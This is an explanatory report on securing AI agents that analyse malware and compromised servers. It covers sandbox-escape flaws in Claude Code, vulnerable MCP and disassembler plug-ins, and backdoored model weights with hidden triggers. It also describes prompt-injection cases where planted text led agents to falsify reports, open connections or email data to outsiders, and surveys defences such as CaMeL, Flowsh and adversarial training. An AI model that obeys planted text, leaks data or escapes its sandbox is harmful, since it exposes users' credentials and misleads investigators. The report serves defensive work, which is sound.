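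Sometimes the agent chooses which plug-in to install. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install abandoned MCP servers they know from their training data, and that nobody is patching the serious flaws in these servers. A blue team can prevent this by keeping a list of approved plug-ins and versions and blocking the agent from installing anything else. Someone then has to maintain the list, or it will fill up with abandoned plug-ins too.

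### Flaws in disassemblers and their plug-ins

Plug-ins that aren't malicious can also have flaws that let an attacker in. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 entries from the CVE catalogue and confirmed 24 as MCP vulnerabilities, most of them high or critical. Many let an attacker run commands or reach files outside the permitted folder. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) also searched projects' own advisories and issues, and found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Neither total is a good measure of how common such flaws are, since researchers have examined only some of the servers.

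One of the flaws directly affects malware analysts who use the plug-in for radare2, a free disassembler. The plug-in's filter was meant to block dangerous commands, but in version 1.6.0 and earlier an outsider could get past it and run any command on the analyst's machine, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-6942* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The entry, dated 23 April 2026, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting radareorg/radare2-mcp package* (2026) lists all versions before 1.7.0 as vulnerable. An agent misled by text in a malware sample could presumably have sent the plug-in the same kind of input, because passing commands to the disassembler is its normal work.

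The disassemblers behind the plug-ins also have flaws. In April 2026 Calif, the firm that later reported one of the PHP flaws, announced ways to run code through four reverse-engineering products: Ghidra, radare2, IDA Pro and Binary Ninja Sidekick. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that the firm's researchers found all four flaws with Claude or Codex. For radare2, the model read the patch for an earlier flaw and noticed that it repaired only one of two unsafe fields. The maintainers fixed the other immediately.

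Opening a malicious Ghidra project could connect the analyst's computer to an attacker's server, which could then run code on it. Calif published the details before a fixed version was available. OSV's *CVE-2026-52751* (2026) records that the flaw affected Ghidra versions before 12.1. In IDA, a manipulated analysis database could have a similar effect during routine work. Calif's *Using IDA to Find Bugs in IDA (with Claude)* reports that Claude found this flaw by reading IDA's own decompiled code through an MCP plug-in. IDA's maker, Hex-Rays, fixed it in version 9.3sp2 by allowing only a short list of compiler options.

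These two attacks work through project files, which hold an analyst's work in progress. Analysts share these files and may open a colleague's on their main computer, even if they keep the malware itself in a virtual machine. An agent asked to continue someone else's analysis could do the same. Project files from outside the team belong in the same isolated environment as the malware.

Hex-Rays now offers an official, free and open-source MCP server for IDA, which makes it easier to avoid imitations and know where fixes will appear. But official products can also be tampered with, as Trivy was. Running the disassembler and plug-in in a virtual machine without network access limits the damage from a flaw or a tampered update, as long as the isolation holds.

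### Flaws in the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox restricts the commands the agent runs, but the main Claude Code program operates outside it. Several flaws in 2026 let code inside the sandbox use the main program to escape.

The first involved Claude Code's settings, which can contain commands that run automatically when it starts. The sandbox prevented restricted code from changing one settings file, but not from creating a second one if it was missing. Malicious code could therefore create the second file and add its own commands, which would run outside the sandbox the next time the user started Claude Code. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, published the record, *CVE-2026-25725*, on 6 February 2026.

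The second flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-39861*, involved symbolic links, which are small files that point to another location. Restricted code could not write outside the project folder, but it could create a link inside the folder that led elsewhere. When the main program wrote to a path through that link, it changed a file outside the folder without asking the user. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker first had to get hostile text into the agent's prompt. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.64, before the record was published on 20 April.

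The RoguePlanet flaw in Microsoft Defender was of the same type. A team that tested only whether restricted commands could write outside the folder would have concluded that Claude Code's sandbox worked. The team would also have needed to test what the main program did with files those commands left behind.

A third flaw affected versions from 2.1.38 up to the fix in 2.1.163, so it was still present after the repair in 2.1.64. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), published on 29 June, describes an attack through Claude Code's handling of worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project. If a user ran Claude Code on a malicious repository, much as they might when reviewing a stranger's code, the attacker could overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the sandbox.

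These repairs complicate pinning. Users with automatic updates got the 2.1.64 fix, but a team that froze Claude Code at that version to guard against tampered updates would have kept the third flaw until someone changed the pin. Pinning is safer than automatic updating only if someone reads the security notices and acts on them quickly.

Running the whole harness in a disposable virtual machine helps with undiscovered flaws, because any file the main program overwrites by mistake is inside the virtual machine. But an analyst who copies the project folder to the next machine could also copy a planted settings file, so it is better to keep only the report and fetch the original material again.

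### What a checksum shows about model weights

A team that runs an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, also depends on the model's weights, a large file of numbers. The team can compute the file's checksum and compare it with the one the developer published. A match shows that the download is complete and that nobody altered it on the way. If the developer signed the file, the team can also check who released it. As with Trivy, these checks offer little protection against someone who controls the developer's release process.

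Neither check shows how the model behaves. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could make a model classify any file containing a certain mark as harmless. The published weights would include that behaviour and still match their checksum. An expert reading a scanner's source code may find an added function, but nobody can yet interpret a large model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden rule.

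Testing the model on known malware, harmless files and planted instructions helps find behaviour that appears often. It would reveal a hidden trigger only by luck, because almost none of the possible test files would contain it.

A team that uses a model converted by someone else has to trust that party as well as the original developer. Quantising a model, as Nvidia did with Hugging Face's version of GLM-5.2, changes the file, so its checksum cannot match the one for Z.ai's original. The team can trust the company that converted the model, or verify the original and convert it itself if it has the hardware. It should also choose a file format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, because some older formats can run code when loaded.

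The checksum is still worth recording because it lets the team confirm before each investigation that it is using the exact model it tested. Customers of a hosted model have no file to check and rely on the provider to tell them when the model changes. A second opinion from an unrelated developer's model is more useful against a hidden trigger than against a planted lie, which could mislead both models. Two models are unlikely to share a trigger unless one was trained on the other's output or both were trained on the same tampered data.

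## Open Investigator and designs that limit a misled agent

A blue team that tests its model and verifies its tools can still end up with a misled agent. How much harm follows depends on the design around the agent. Open Investigator, a free program for examining a server that someone may have broken into, is a minor project but simple enough to show clearly what read-only tools can prevent. The description of how it works comes from its maintainer, Qimin Zhao of the company Arvanta Cyber.

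### A read-only investigator

Investigations often start with a weak clue, such as a suspicious address in a log or an administrator's login at an odd hour. In *What safety boundary should an AI incident investigation tool have?*, Zhao considers an agent useful at this stage because it can suggest where to look next. Letting it change anything would be risky, because nobody yet understands the case well enough to know which files to delete or which services to restart.

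Open Investigator runs on the suspect server and gives the model 16 fixed tools instead of a shell. The tools collect evidence such as login records, running processes, network connections, web logs and recently changed files. In safe mode, the model can use only these tools. In investigator mode, it can also request ordinary commands, and a filter blocks those that would change the server. The heaviest diagnostics, such as copying a Java program's working memory, need separate approval, which the model cannot bypass by requesting the command itself.

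The program does not block addresses, stop processes, delete files or disable accounts. People have to take those steps themselves after reading the results.

Each run leaves a case folder. According to Zhao's *Turning first-pass host evidence into a DFIR handoff report*, the folder contains the original question, evidence records with IDs, a log of the commands the program allowed or refused, and a report. The report should cite the records and list what nobody checked, such as whether any data left the server. A colleague who doubts a sentence can then look up the evidence for it.

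*AI Malware Analysis Needs Evidence Packets* recommends similar records for suspicious files. The agent would state what could disprove each finding, and a second pass would challenge the findings and mark the unsupported ones.

### Hijacked actions and leaks

An instruction that an intruder leaves in a web log may completely mislead the model, but in safe mode the model has no tool for running a program, changing the firewall or deleting a log. The same restriction would have kept the agents in Friendly Fire from starting the hidden program, and the agent in Tenet's firewall-log attack from changing the DNS settings.

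Investigator mode offers less protection because its filter has to recognise every command that could cause a change. Many commands that normally just read files have options that write to them or start other programs. The radare2 plug-in also relied on a filter that an outsider could get past.

Read-only tools can leak data too. Command histories and process listings often contain passwords, and if the model is hosted, its provider would receive them. In a May 2026 Reddit post, reproduced in OffSeq's *What safety boundary would you expect*, Zhao asked defenders whether they would require support for offline models before trusting the tool. Even with a local model, a misled agent could copy a password into a report that the team shares with others.

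### False reports

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that help investigators examine seized devices, where the suspect may have written most of what the agent reads. Text planted on a device made the agent tested change a conclusion in its report. When the agent could also write files and use the network, planted text made it put a file on the analyst's computer and open a connection that could have warned the suspect. Without those permissions, planted text could still have caused the false conclusion, but the agent could not have written the file or opened the connection.

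These attacks worked under specific circumstances, and false claims often fail to mislead a model. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thornton tested eight code-review models on code with planted comments saying it had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the models' verdicts.

Open Investigator's evidence IDs make some false reports easier to catch. A reader who checks a login the model invented will find no record of it, but the report can correctly cite a false explanation that an intruder wrote into a log. Omissions are even harder to notice because the report gives the reader nothing to look up. The harness could help by listing the records the report does not cite, starting with any that conventional detection rules flagged.

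Agents also miss a lot when nobody is trying to deceive them. *SecRespond* (2026) gave agents a copy of a compromised server's disk and alerts from a security product. On average, they detected 75.4% of what the benchmark calls intrusion entities, but only 58.8% of the persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder keep access to a machine. The agents handled problems that the alerts pointed to but struggled to search the disk unprompted. A report that lists no persistence mechanism is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

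### Evidence from a compromised server

Open Investigator runs on the suspect server, so it has to get its evidence through that server's operating system. An intruder with administrator rights may control what the operating system returns.

TechTarget's *Malware Forensics Field Guide for Linux Systems* gives the example of T0rnkit, a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence). The rootkit had altered `ps` and `top`, which list running programs, and `md5sum`, which computes checksums. An administrator who suspected `ps` and checked it with `md5sum` would have been relying on another altered program.

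An agent that receives a process list missing the intruder's program will write a false report, even if it reasons perfectly and resists every injection. Signing Open Investigator's program files, another measure Zhao asked defenders about, would help show that nobody had altered the tool, but not that the server gives it true answers.

The case folder has the same weakness while it stays on the server, because an intruder with administrator rights could edit the evidence and the command log. The team should copy the folder elsewhere as soon as the run ends and compare it with records the intruder could not reach, as Hugging Face did with the logs it recovered.

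### Collecting first and analysing elsewhere

The alternative is to copy the evidence and run the agent on another machine. A responder copies the server's disk and, if possible, its memory, computes a checksum for each copy and stores the originals. The agent examines a read-only working copy. Altered programs such as T0rnkit's `ps` are only files to inspect, because the analyst uses their own tools. The intruder also cannot edit the agent's log or react to the investigation by deleting files.

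This takes longer, and some evidence exists only while the server is running. According to TechTarget, many rootkit checks work on a copied disk, but others, such as scanning running processes, need the live system. A memory copy preserves some of this evidence, but the program that makes the copy usually runs on the compromised server and can receive false data too. Virtual servers are easier because their operator can often copy the disk and memory from outside.

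The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tested this arrangement in Find Evil!, a contest it held from April to June 2026. SANS reports that the contest drew 291 entries, fewer than half of which met the submission requirements, and that 90 incident responders helped judge it. The winning harnesses gave a model read-only evidence and a fixed set of tools without a shell, and rejected any finding that could not be traced to a real file or log entry. One judge ran the first-placed agent, Mulder, on a test disk image, where it found 119 of 143 traces of the compromise (83%).

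SANS was promoting its own contest, but the judges did attack the entries. They tried to make the agents alter evidence, reach files outside the permitted folders and run injected commands. These tests all concern an agent's actions. SANS does not list a test of whether text in the evidence could make an agent drop a true finding.

Every entrant had to build on Protocol SIFT, SANS's experimental system for running forensic tools with AI. SANS warns that nobody has validated it for forensic soundness and that a trained investigator must interpret its results.

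A team can combine the two approaches by using a tool like Open Investigator for a quick first look and then checking the important points on a copy. A process that appears in the memory copy but not in the live listing would be a strong sign of a rootkit. An agent that analyzes the copy on another machine still reads any text the intruder planted, and that text can mislead it.

### Fixing the plan before reading the evidence

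Some designs assume that hostile text will reach the model, and they limit what that text can influence. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so their designs restrict the agent to particular kinds of task.

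In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model chooses its actions before it sees any untrusted data. For example, an analyst might ask whether an address had accessed a server. Using only that question, the model plans to search the login records and the web logs, in that order, and then write a report. The harness carries out exactly those steps. A hostile line in the web log cannot add another step, but it can still affect the report's contents.

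Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limit in an office assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot make the assistant write to anyone else, but it can change the message the boss receives.

A fixed plan works poorly for an investigation because the next step usually depends on the last result. In *How I would use local read-only AI for first-pass server incident response*, Zhao would check recently changed web files if an address appeared in the web logs, and accounts and command histories if it appeared in the login records. A plan can include both branches, but it cannot provide for a discovery that nobody expected. A person can then start a new plan, though this loses some of the agent's speed.

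The map-reduce pattern suits large sets of files. A separate model without tools reads each file and returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no, and the harness combines the answers. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the system looks for invoices, and a hostile file can at most get itself misclassified as an invoice. In malware triage, the attacker's main aim is often to have one file pass as harmless. The pattern still allows that, but it stops the file from influencing the verdicts on other files.

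### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

In 2023, Willison proposed a more flexible design, the dual LLM pattern, which splits the agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an address from a log, for example, ordinary software stores the address under a label. The privileged model can then use the label to have the harness search for the address, without seeing the address itself.

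CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the privileged model writes a short Python program that contains the whole plan. A special interpreter runs the program and sends untrusted text to the quarantined model. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and checks the values against security rules before each tool call. A rule might stop the program from emailing private data to someone not allowed to read it.

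*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox. A misled agent in a sandbox that allows email can send confidential data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block the message based on where the data came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, and suggests a simpler, purpose-built language.

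*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states that the split prevents an injection from adding a tool call. The injection can only make an answer from the quarantined model wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. For a blue team, that answer may be the main thing the agent is meant to produce. If the analyst asks whether the logs show an intrusion, the quarantined model has to decide, and it reads everything the intruder wrote.

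Tracking where data came from can also miss a leak. Suppose a program sends one harmless message if a secret note contains a 1 and a different harmless message if it does not. Neither message includes any part of the note, so a check on the messages' contents finds nothing wrong. But someone who sees which message arrives learns whether the note contains a 1. To prevent this, the system must also track which data influenced the program's choices.

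### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL was not enough in systems where one agent delegates work to others. In one test, the user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent had the records summarised and put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user, so it followed the hidden instruction and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

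Sentry's agent Seer had passed a false remedy to a coding agent in much the same way. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, uses an interpreter to enforce separate channels for the instructions and data sent between agents.

The researchers tested five models on 949 tasks with planted instructions. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The benefit depended heavily on the model, because without CaMeL, GPT-4.1 followed the planted instructions in 36.1% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in none. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because an attacker who adapts to the model might do better than the benchmark's attacks.

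CaMeL also made the agents less useful. Using it in each agent lowered the success rate on a separate set of professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL increased that loss by less than one point. Stronger models seem to write better plans without seeing the data. But these experiments used no security rules beyond the fixed plan, and adding rules would probably block some legitimate work. CaMeL might also lower success rates more in investigations than in these tasks, because investigations depend so heavily on unexpected findings.

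### Tracking data through a shell

CaMeL needs tools whose effects are clear in advance, such as one that sends an email. But a shell command can start other programs and open files that don't appear in its text. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks what each command actually does.

The Flowsh shell labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It runs each command in a sandbox and tracks which files the command opens and which servers it contacts. If a command reads an untrusted file, Flowsh treats everything the command produces afterwards as untrusted. It holds changes to files in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them if the rules allow it. It checks network requests before sending them, because they can't be undone. If the rules don't allow a change or request, Flowsh asks the user. The labels stay with the files, so they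 still apply in later sessions.

The researchers ran GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks, three times each, and on 19 attacks based on those tasks. They assumed the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once it had read the hostile text, so the results do not depend on how well the model resists injection. The table compares Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes.

| Setup | Tasks completed with approvals | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals |
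|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

When nobody was available to approve actions, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Of those 33, it completed all 6 that combined untrusted data with only public information, but just 6 of the 27 that combined it with confidential information. Most security investigations combine untrusted and confidential data, because the intruder may have written part of a log that also contains the company's secrets.

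With a simulated user approving actions, Flowsh completed 21 of those 27 runs, with about 2.5 approval requests per completed task. The simulated user always made the right decision, unlike most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Real users of Flowsh might do better than those testers because it requests approval less often and shows what data could leak. In 39 of 45 attacks, its first request concerned the attack itself, so the user would not yet be tired from earlier requests.

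*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, had identified slowness as an obstacle to this kind of tracking. In a speed test, Flowsh took 0.4 to 1 second per command, while the lax sandbox took less than 0.1 seconds. An analyst waiting for a model's reply would hardly notice the delay, but it adds up over thousands of commands.

Flowsh restricts what a misled agent can change or send, but the model and the analyst are still responsible for the accuracy of the agent's report. A harness could help the analyst by using Flowsh's labels to show which conclusions rest on untrusted files, although in an investigation nearly all of them would.

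### Training models to resist injection

Developers can also try to make the model itself harder to mislead. In adversarial training, an automated attacker writes injections, and the developer keeps those that work and trains the model to complete the user's task without obeying them. Collecting more successful attacks might improve the defence.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November. The researchers ran two published attack programs against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% of tasks and produced 4,282 working injections, while PISmith succeeded on 69% and produced 7,132. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, then tried three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. The most effective kind hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's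 larger collection in 47.5% of cases and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, which covered two models and two training methods, but the evidence is limited. Each test had only 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The largest difference was 19 hijacked tasks with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller one. The other three comparisons differed by only one or two tasks, and one of them favoured the larger collection.

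He and colleagues think the attack programs kept reusing the same few tricks. Once a program succeeds by claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning its reward by rewording that claim. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. The trained model may then learn to resist thousands of versions of one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

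The researchers built an attack program that earns an extra reward when a successful injection uses a new technique. It produced 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, more than either of the others, and models trained on its collections did best in all four comparisons. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. When a vendor says it has trained a model on thousands of attacks, a defender should ask how many different techniques those attacks include.

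The complete method, PIPETTE, also trains the agent to reason before it acts. The agent looks for instructions in the latest tool output and checks that each planned tool call serves the user's request. On a standard benchmark, prewritten attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B 33.3% of the time without a defence, 1.7% with CaMeL and 0.5% with PIPETTE. The model completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 57.7% with CaMeL and 65.0% with PIPETTE.

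PIPETTE did less well against attackers who revised their text over as many as 250 attempts, and who still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. That is a large improvement for gpt-oss-20B, on which the more effective of the two adaptive attacks had succeeded 92.5% of the time before training. But the attacker used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might find more weaknesses. CaMeL's fixed plan prevents an attacker's text from adding tool calls, however clever the text is, provided the interpreter works. Training and CaMeL are therefore more useful together than either alone.

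These tests count an attack as successful when the agent carries out the attacker's task. An agent that accepts an intruder's false explanation for a strange login may pass both of PIPETTE's checks, because the explanation contains no instruction and the analyst asked for the report. Developers could train models on such deceptions too, using malware with cover stories like those in *ALIBI*. They would also need many harmless files with similar but true explanations, or the model might learn to distrust every explanation.

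## A worked threat model for one analyst's laptop

An employee has downloaded a program from an unfamiliar website. A security analyst saves the file on a work laptop and asks an AI agent to determine whether it is malicious. The agent can read files, run commands and use a disassembler through an MCP plug-in, all with the analyst's permissions. The harness runs on the laptop, and the model runs on a provider's servers. This invented example uses an ordinary setup.

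### What the analyst has to protect

The laptop holds saved passwords, a token for the company's log system and the key that the harness uses to reach the model provider. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts every credential available to an agent as part of its "blast radius", the damage a failure could do. That includes sessions where the user is already logged in, which are easy to forget because nobody gave the agent a password.

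A folder on the same laptop contains evidence and draft reports from other cases. An intruder could read them to learn what the company knows, or edit them and ruin an investigation. The company can replace a stolen password, but it can't undo the disclosure of a report. The laptop also connects to internal servers that outsiders can't reach from the internet.

The last asset is the agent's verdict, which is probably what the program's author cares about most. If the agent calls the program harmless, the analyst closes the case and the employee keeps using the program. A list of things a thief could copy would omit the verdict.

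### Entry points and assumptions

Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, recommends listing every channel through which an attacker could introduce content, then following each one through the agent and asking at every step what would stop the attack. On the laptop, the obvious channel is the file, including its name, readable text and decompiled code. The agent may also look up the file's fingerprint on a website where strangers leave comments. The plug-in's description reaches the model before the file or the comments do. An attacker could also introduce content through updates to the harness, plug-in and disassembler.

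Schneider warns that checking one component at a time misses attacks in which every component works as designed. In such an attack on this laptop, the disassembler correctly extracts a sentence the attacker planted, and the model reads it and proposes a command. The harness allows the command because the analyst has allowed similar ones, and the network carries the result to the attacker.

The analyst still has to take some things for granted:

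- The operating system, harness and disassembler were sound before the analysis began.
- The harness enforces its permission rules.
- The model provider keeps the prompts confidential.
- If the agent wrongly clears a malicious program, some other control will eventually notice it.

This list should not include the model's ability to ignore text in the file. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary one, but he thinks the weakness is built into language models. Designers should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could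 do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### What each kind of compromise gives the attacker

A false report gives the attacker time. The program stays on the employee's computer, and anyone who reviews the agent's log sees a normal analysis that found the program clean.

An attacker who hijacks the agent's actions can reach whatever the analyst's account can reach. Schneider checks agent sessions for Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Microsoft warns against a similar combination in AI workflows. The laptop session has all three, so a planted instruction could make the agent read the password store or another case and send the contents out. Even without an outside connection, the agent could alter the other case files.

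Someone who tampers with the plug-in or harness gets the same access in every analysis until somebody removes the component. The attacker probably doesn't know of this analyst. The people who altered Trivy collected credentials from everyone who ran it, and a similar attacker would be more likely to steal the laptop's keys than to falsify a verdict about one program.

### An illustrative calculation

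The following figures are invented to show how the parts of the estimate fit together. Suppose the analyst's team examines 1,000 files a month, 1% of them carry an injection meant to produce a clean verdict, and 12% of those injections succeed:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.12 = 1.2 false reports a month

That is about 14 a year. Measured success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, so a team should replace the 12% with the rate it measures on its own agent.

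The number of malicious files the team misses depends on what happens after the agent's report. Suppose the analyst compares each clean verdict with a conventional scanner's result and with the program's behaviour in a sandbox, and thereby catches three false reports in four. The team then misses 0.3 malicious files a month, or roughly one every three months. If a clean verdict closes the case automatically, the team misses all 1.2 a month, four times as many, even though the model and the attackers are the same.

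A successful injection can do more damage if the laptop holds credentials. If the same ten injections tried to steal the log system's token and succeeded equally often, there would be 1.2 thefts a month, and the first might be enough to expose every log the company keeps. Checking the report afterwards would not undo the theft. Keeping the token off the laptop would prevent these injections from stealing it.

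A fixed success rate also understates the risk from an attacker who can retry. Even at 12%, someone who sends the team ten differently worded files has about a 72% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent. Revising the text after each failure should improve those odds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 adaptive attempts. A team that used the single-attempt figure in its calculation would expect less than one false report every eight years.

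The attacker can then reuse the text that worked. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, one successful prompt made Claude send out credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. That prompt reached Claude through a deceived employee, so text hidden in a file might be less reliable. But if the attacker found equally reliable text and used it in all ten files, the monthly figures would be eight times as high.

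| Success rate of the planted text | False reports left if the analyst catches three in four | False reports left if the verdict closes the case |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 96% | 2.4 | 9.6 |

David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and may leave traces while doing so. This works if the attacker practises on the company's own agent, but not on a private copy.

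The 1% is no more stable than the 12%, because malware authors choose how often to plant such text and have more reason to do so as more analysts use agents. The files that carry it may also be more dangerous than average, since their authors put extra effort into them.

### The analyst's own code

Suppose the analyst uses the same laptop and agent to look for flaws in a program that the company's own developers wrote. If no outsider wrote any of the text the agent reads, the team can reasonably leave prompt injection out of the threat model.

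David C endorses a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The developers already have access to their own code, so the agent loses little. But they may not have access to the analyst's other cases, and the agent should not have it either.

The threat model can exclude prompt injection only if colleagues wrote everything the agent reads. That is no longer true if the agent reads a copied library or a customer's error report. The analyst can limit the review to folders without outside code and turn off web access, but the review will then miss flaws in the libraries. The threat model still includes tampered components, because a team can run an altered scanner even on code it wrote itself.

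### A disposable machine without network or keys

Now the file is unknown again, but the team runs the agent, its tools and an open-weight model in a virtual machine without a network connection. The machine contains no credentials or data from other cases, and the team deletes it after the analysis.

The NCSC recommends a similar arrangement in interim advice published on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The article reports that the agency wants every agent in a sandbox and, for particularly risky work, prefers a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded beforehand. The strictest of the agency's four levels of network control uses a local model and no external network.

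In this setup, the team can mostly leave hijacked actions out of the threat model, as long as the isolation holds. The agent may well run the attacker's program, but there is no data for the program to steal and no way for it to send any out. The NCSC warns that an agent could find and exploit a weakness in its sandbox, and advises using several layers of isolation. NVIDIA recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel, the core of an operating system, instead of sharing the host's. Anthropic found that established isolation software had been dependable in its products, while a proxy it had built itself had failed. That is a good reason to use a standard virtual machine instead of a homemade sandbox.

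Many teams would rather keep a hosted model, which requires a connection to the provider and a key. The NCSC suggests a proxy that adds credentials to requests without showing them to the agent. The proxy also has to restrict what the agent can do at the provider's address. Anthropic learned to treat permission to contact a domain as permission to use every function available there, possibly including file uploads to a stranger's account. The security of this setup therefore depends on the proxy as well as the virtual machine.

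The false report leaves the machine along with the true ones, so isolation does not reduce the figure of 1.2 a month. It may increase that figure if the local model is easier to mislead than the hosted one. Isolation can also hide activity from the defenders. Companies evaluating Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

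### An automated pipeline

In the third version, employees forward suspicious attachments to an address, and the agent examines each one without an analyst. Software then returns the file to the employee if the agent labels it clean, or deletes it if the agent labels it malicious. People look at a case only when somebody complains.

The team cannot reasonably use a narrower threat model here, because a stranger wrote the material and the verdict takes effect immediately. The pipeline is safe only if the model judges hostile files correctly, and that is the assumption an attacker will try hardest to break. Removing the agent's network access and keys would still limit what a hijacked agent could do, but the attacker only needs it to return the wrong verdict.

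The Five Eyes security agencies cover agents of this kind in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guidance recommends that a person approve high-impact outputs as well as high-impact actions, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. Returning a suspicious file to an employee seems to require approval. The guidance also recommends that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. This would catch some ordinary mistakes, but an agent that an attacker has misled may show no uncertainty.

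Their advice to deny agents write access to logs is more useful against deception, because it preserves a record of which files the agent cleared. Random checks of that record would find errors slowly, though. If the agent made 1.2 errors a month, and people rechecked one clean verdict in twenty and always recognised a false one, they would find an error about every 17 months.

The team would do better to let the agent raise an alarm by itself, but release a file automatically only if both the agent and conventional tools find nothing wrong, and have a person decide the remaining cases. To get a file released automatically, an attacker would then have to deceive the agent and evade the other tools with the same file. Software should also quarantine flagged files instead of deleting them, since someone could plant text that makes the agent condemn a legitimate document.

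### The case for always including compromise

Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* advises practitioners to "assume breach of the LLM" and contain the damage with controls outside the model. Sophos compares this to a change about a decade ago, when defenders stopped trying to prevent all malware from running and began planning for attacks that got through. The argument is particularly strong for malware analysis because attackers write the evidence the agent examines. This analyst's agent handles a hostile file every time a suspicious one turns out to be malicious, which is more often than most office software does.

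One objection is that the argument applies much better to the unknown file than to the company's own code. A blanket assumption of compromise also doesn't help an analyst with one free afternoon decide whether to remove the token from the laptop or set up a second check on verdicts. The calculation suggests that the choice depends on whether verdicts close cases automatically and how much access the token gives.

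Another reason to include compromise everywhere is that an exclusion can become false without anyone noticing. The Five Eyes agencies describe a fictional organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access and reviews its permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow inherits enough access to change contracts and approve payments. On the laptop, someone might save a new token for convenience, or an update might change the default permission mode, as one did for Claude Code in August.

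Regular reviews only partly solve the problem. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, suggests revisiting agent policies every eight weeks. A token saved the day after a review could sit on the laptop unreviewed for almost two months, so it is safer to have changes like this trigger a review.

### The case for including it only sometimes

Precautions take time that a small team may not have. If the analyst spent three minutes checking the evidence behind each of the 1,000 reports, the checks would take 50 hours a month. Even if the analyst caught every false report this way, finding each one would take about 42 hours on average.

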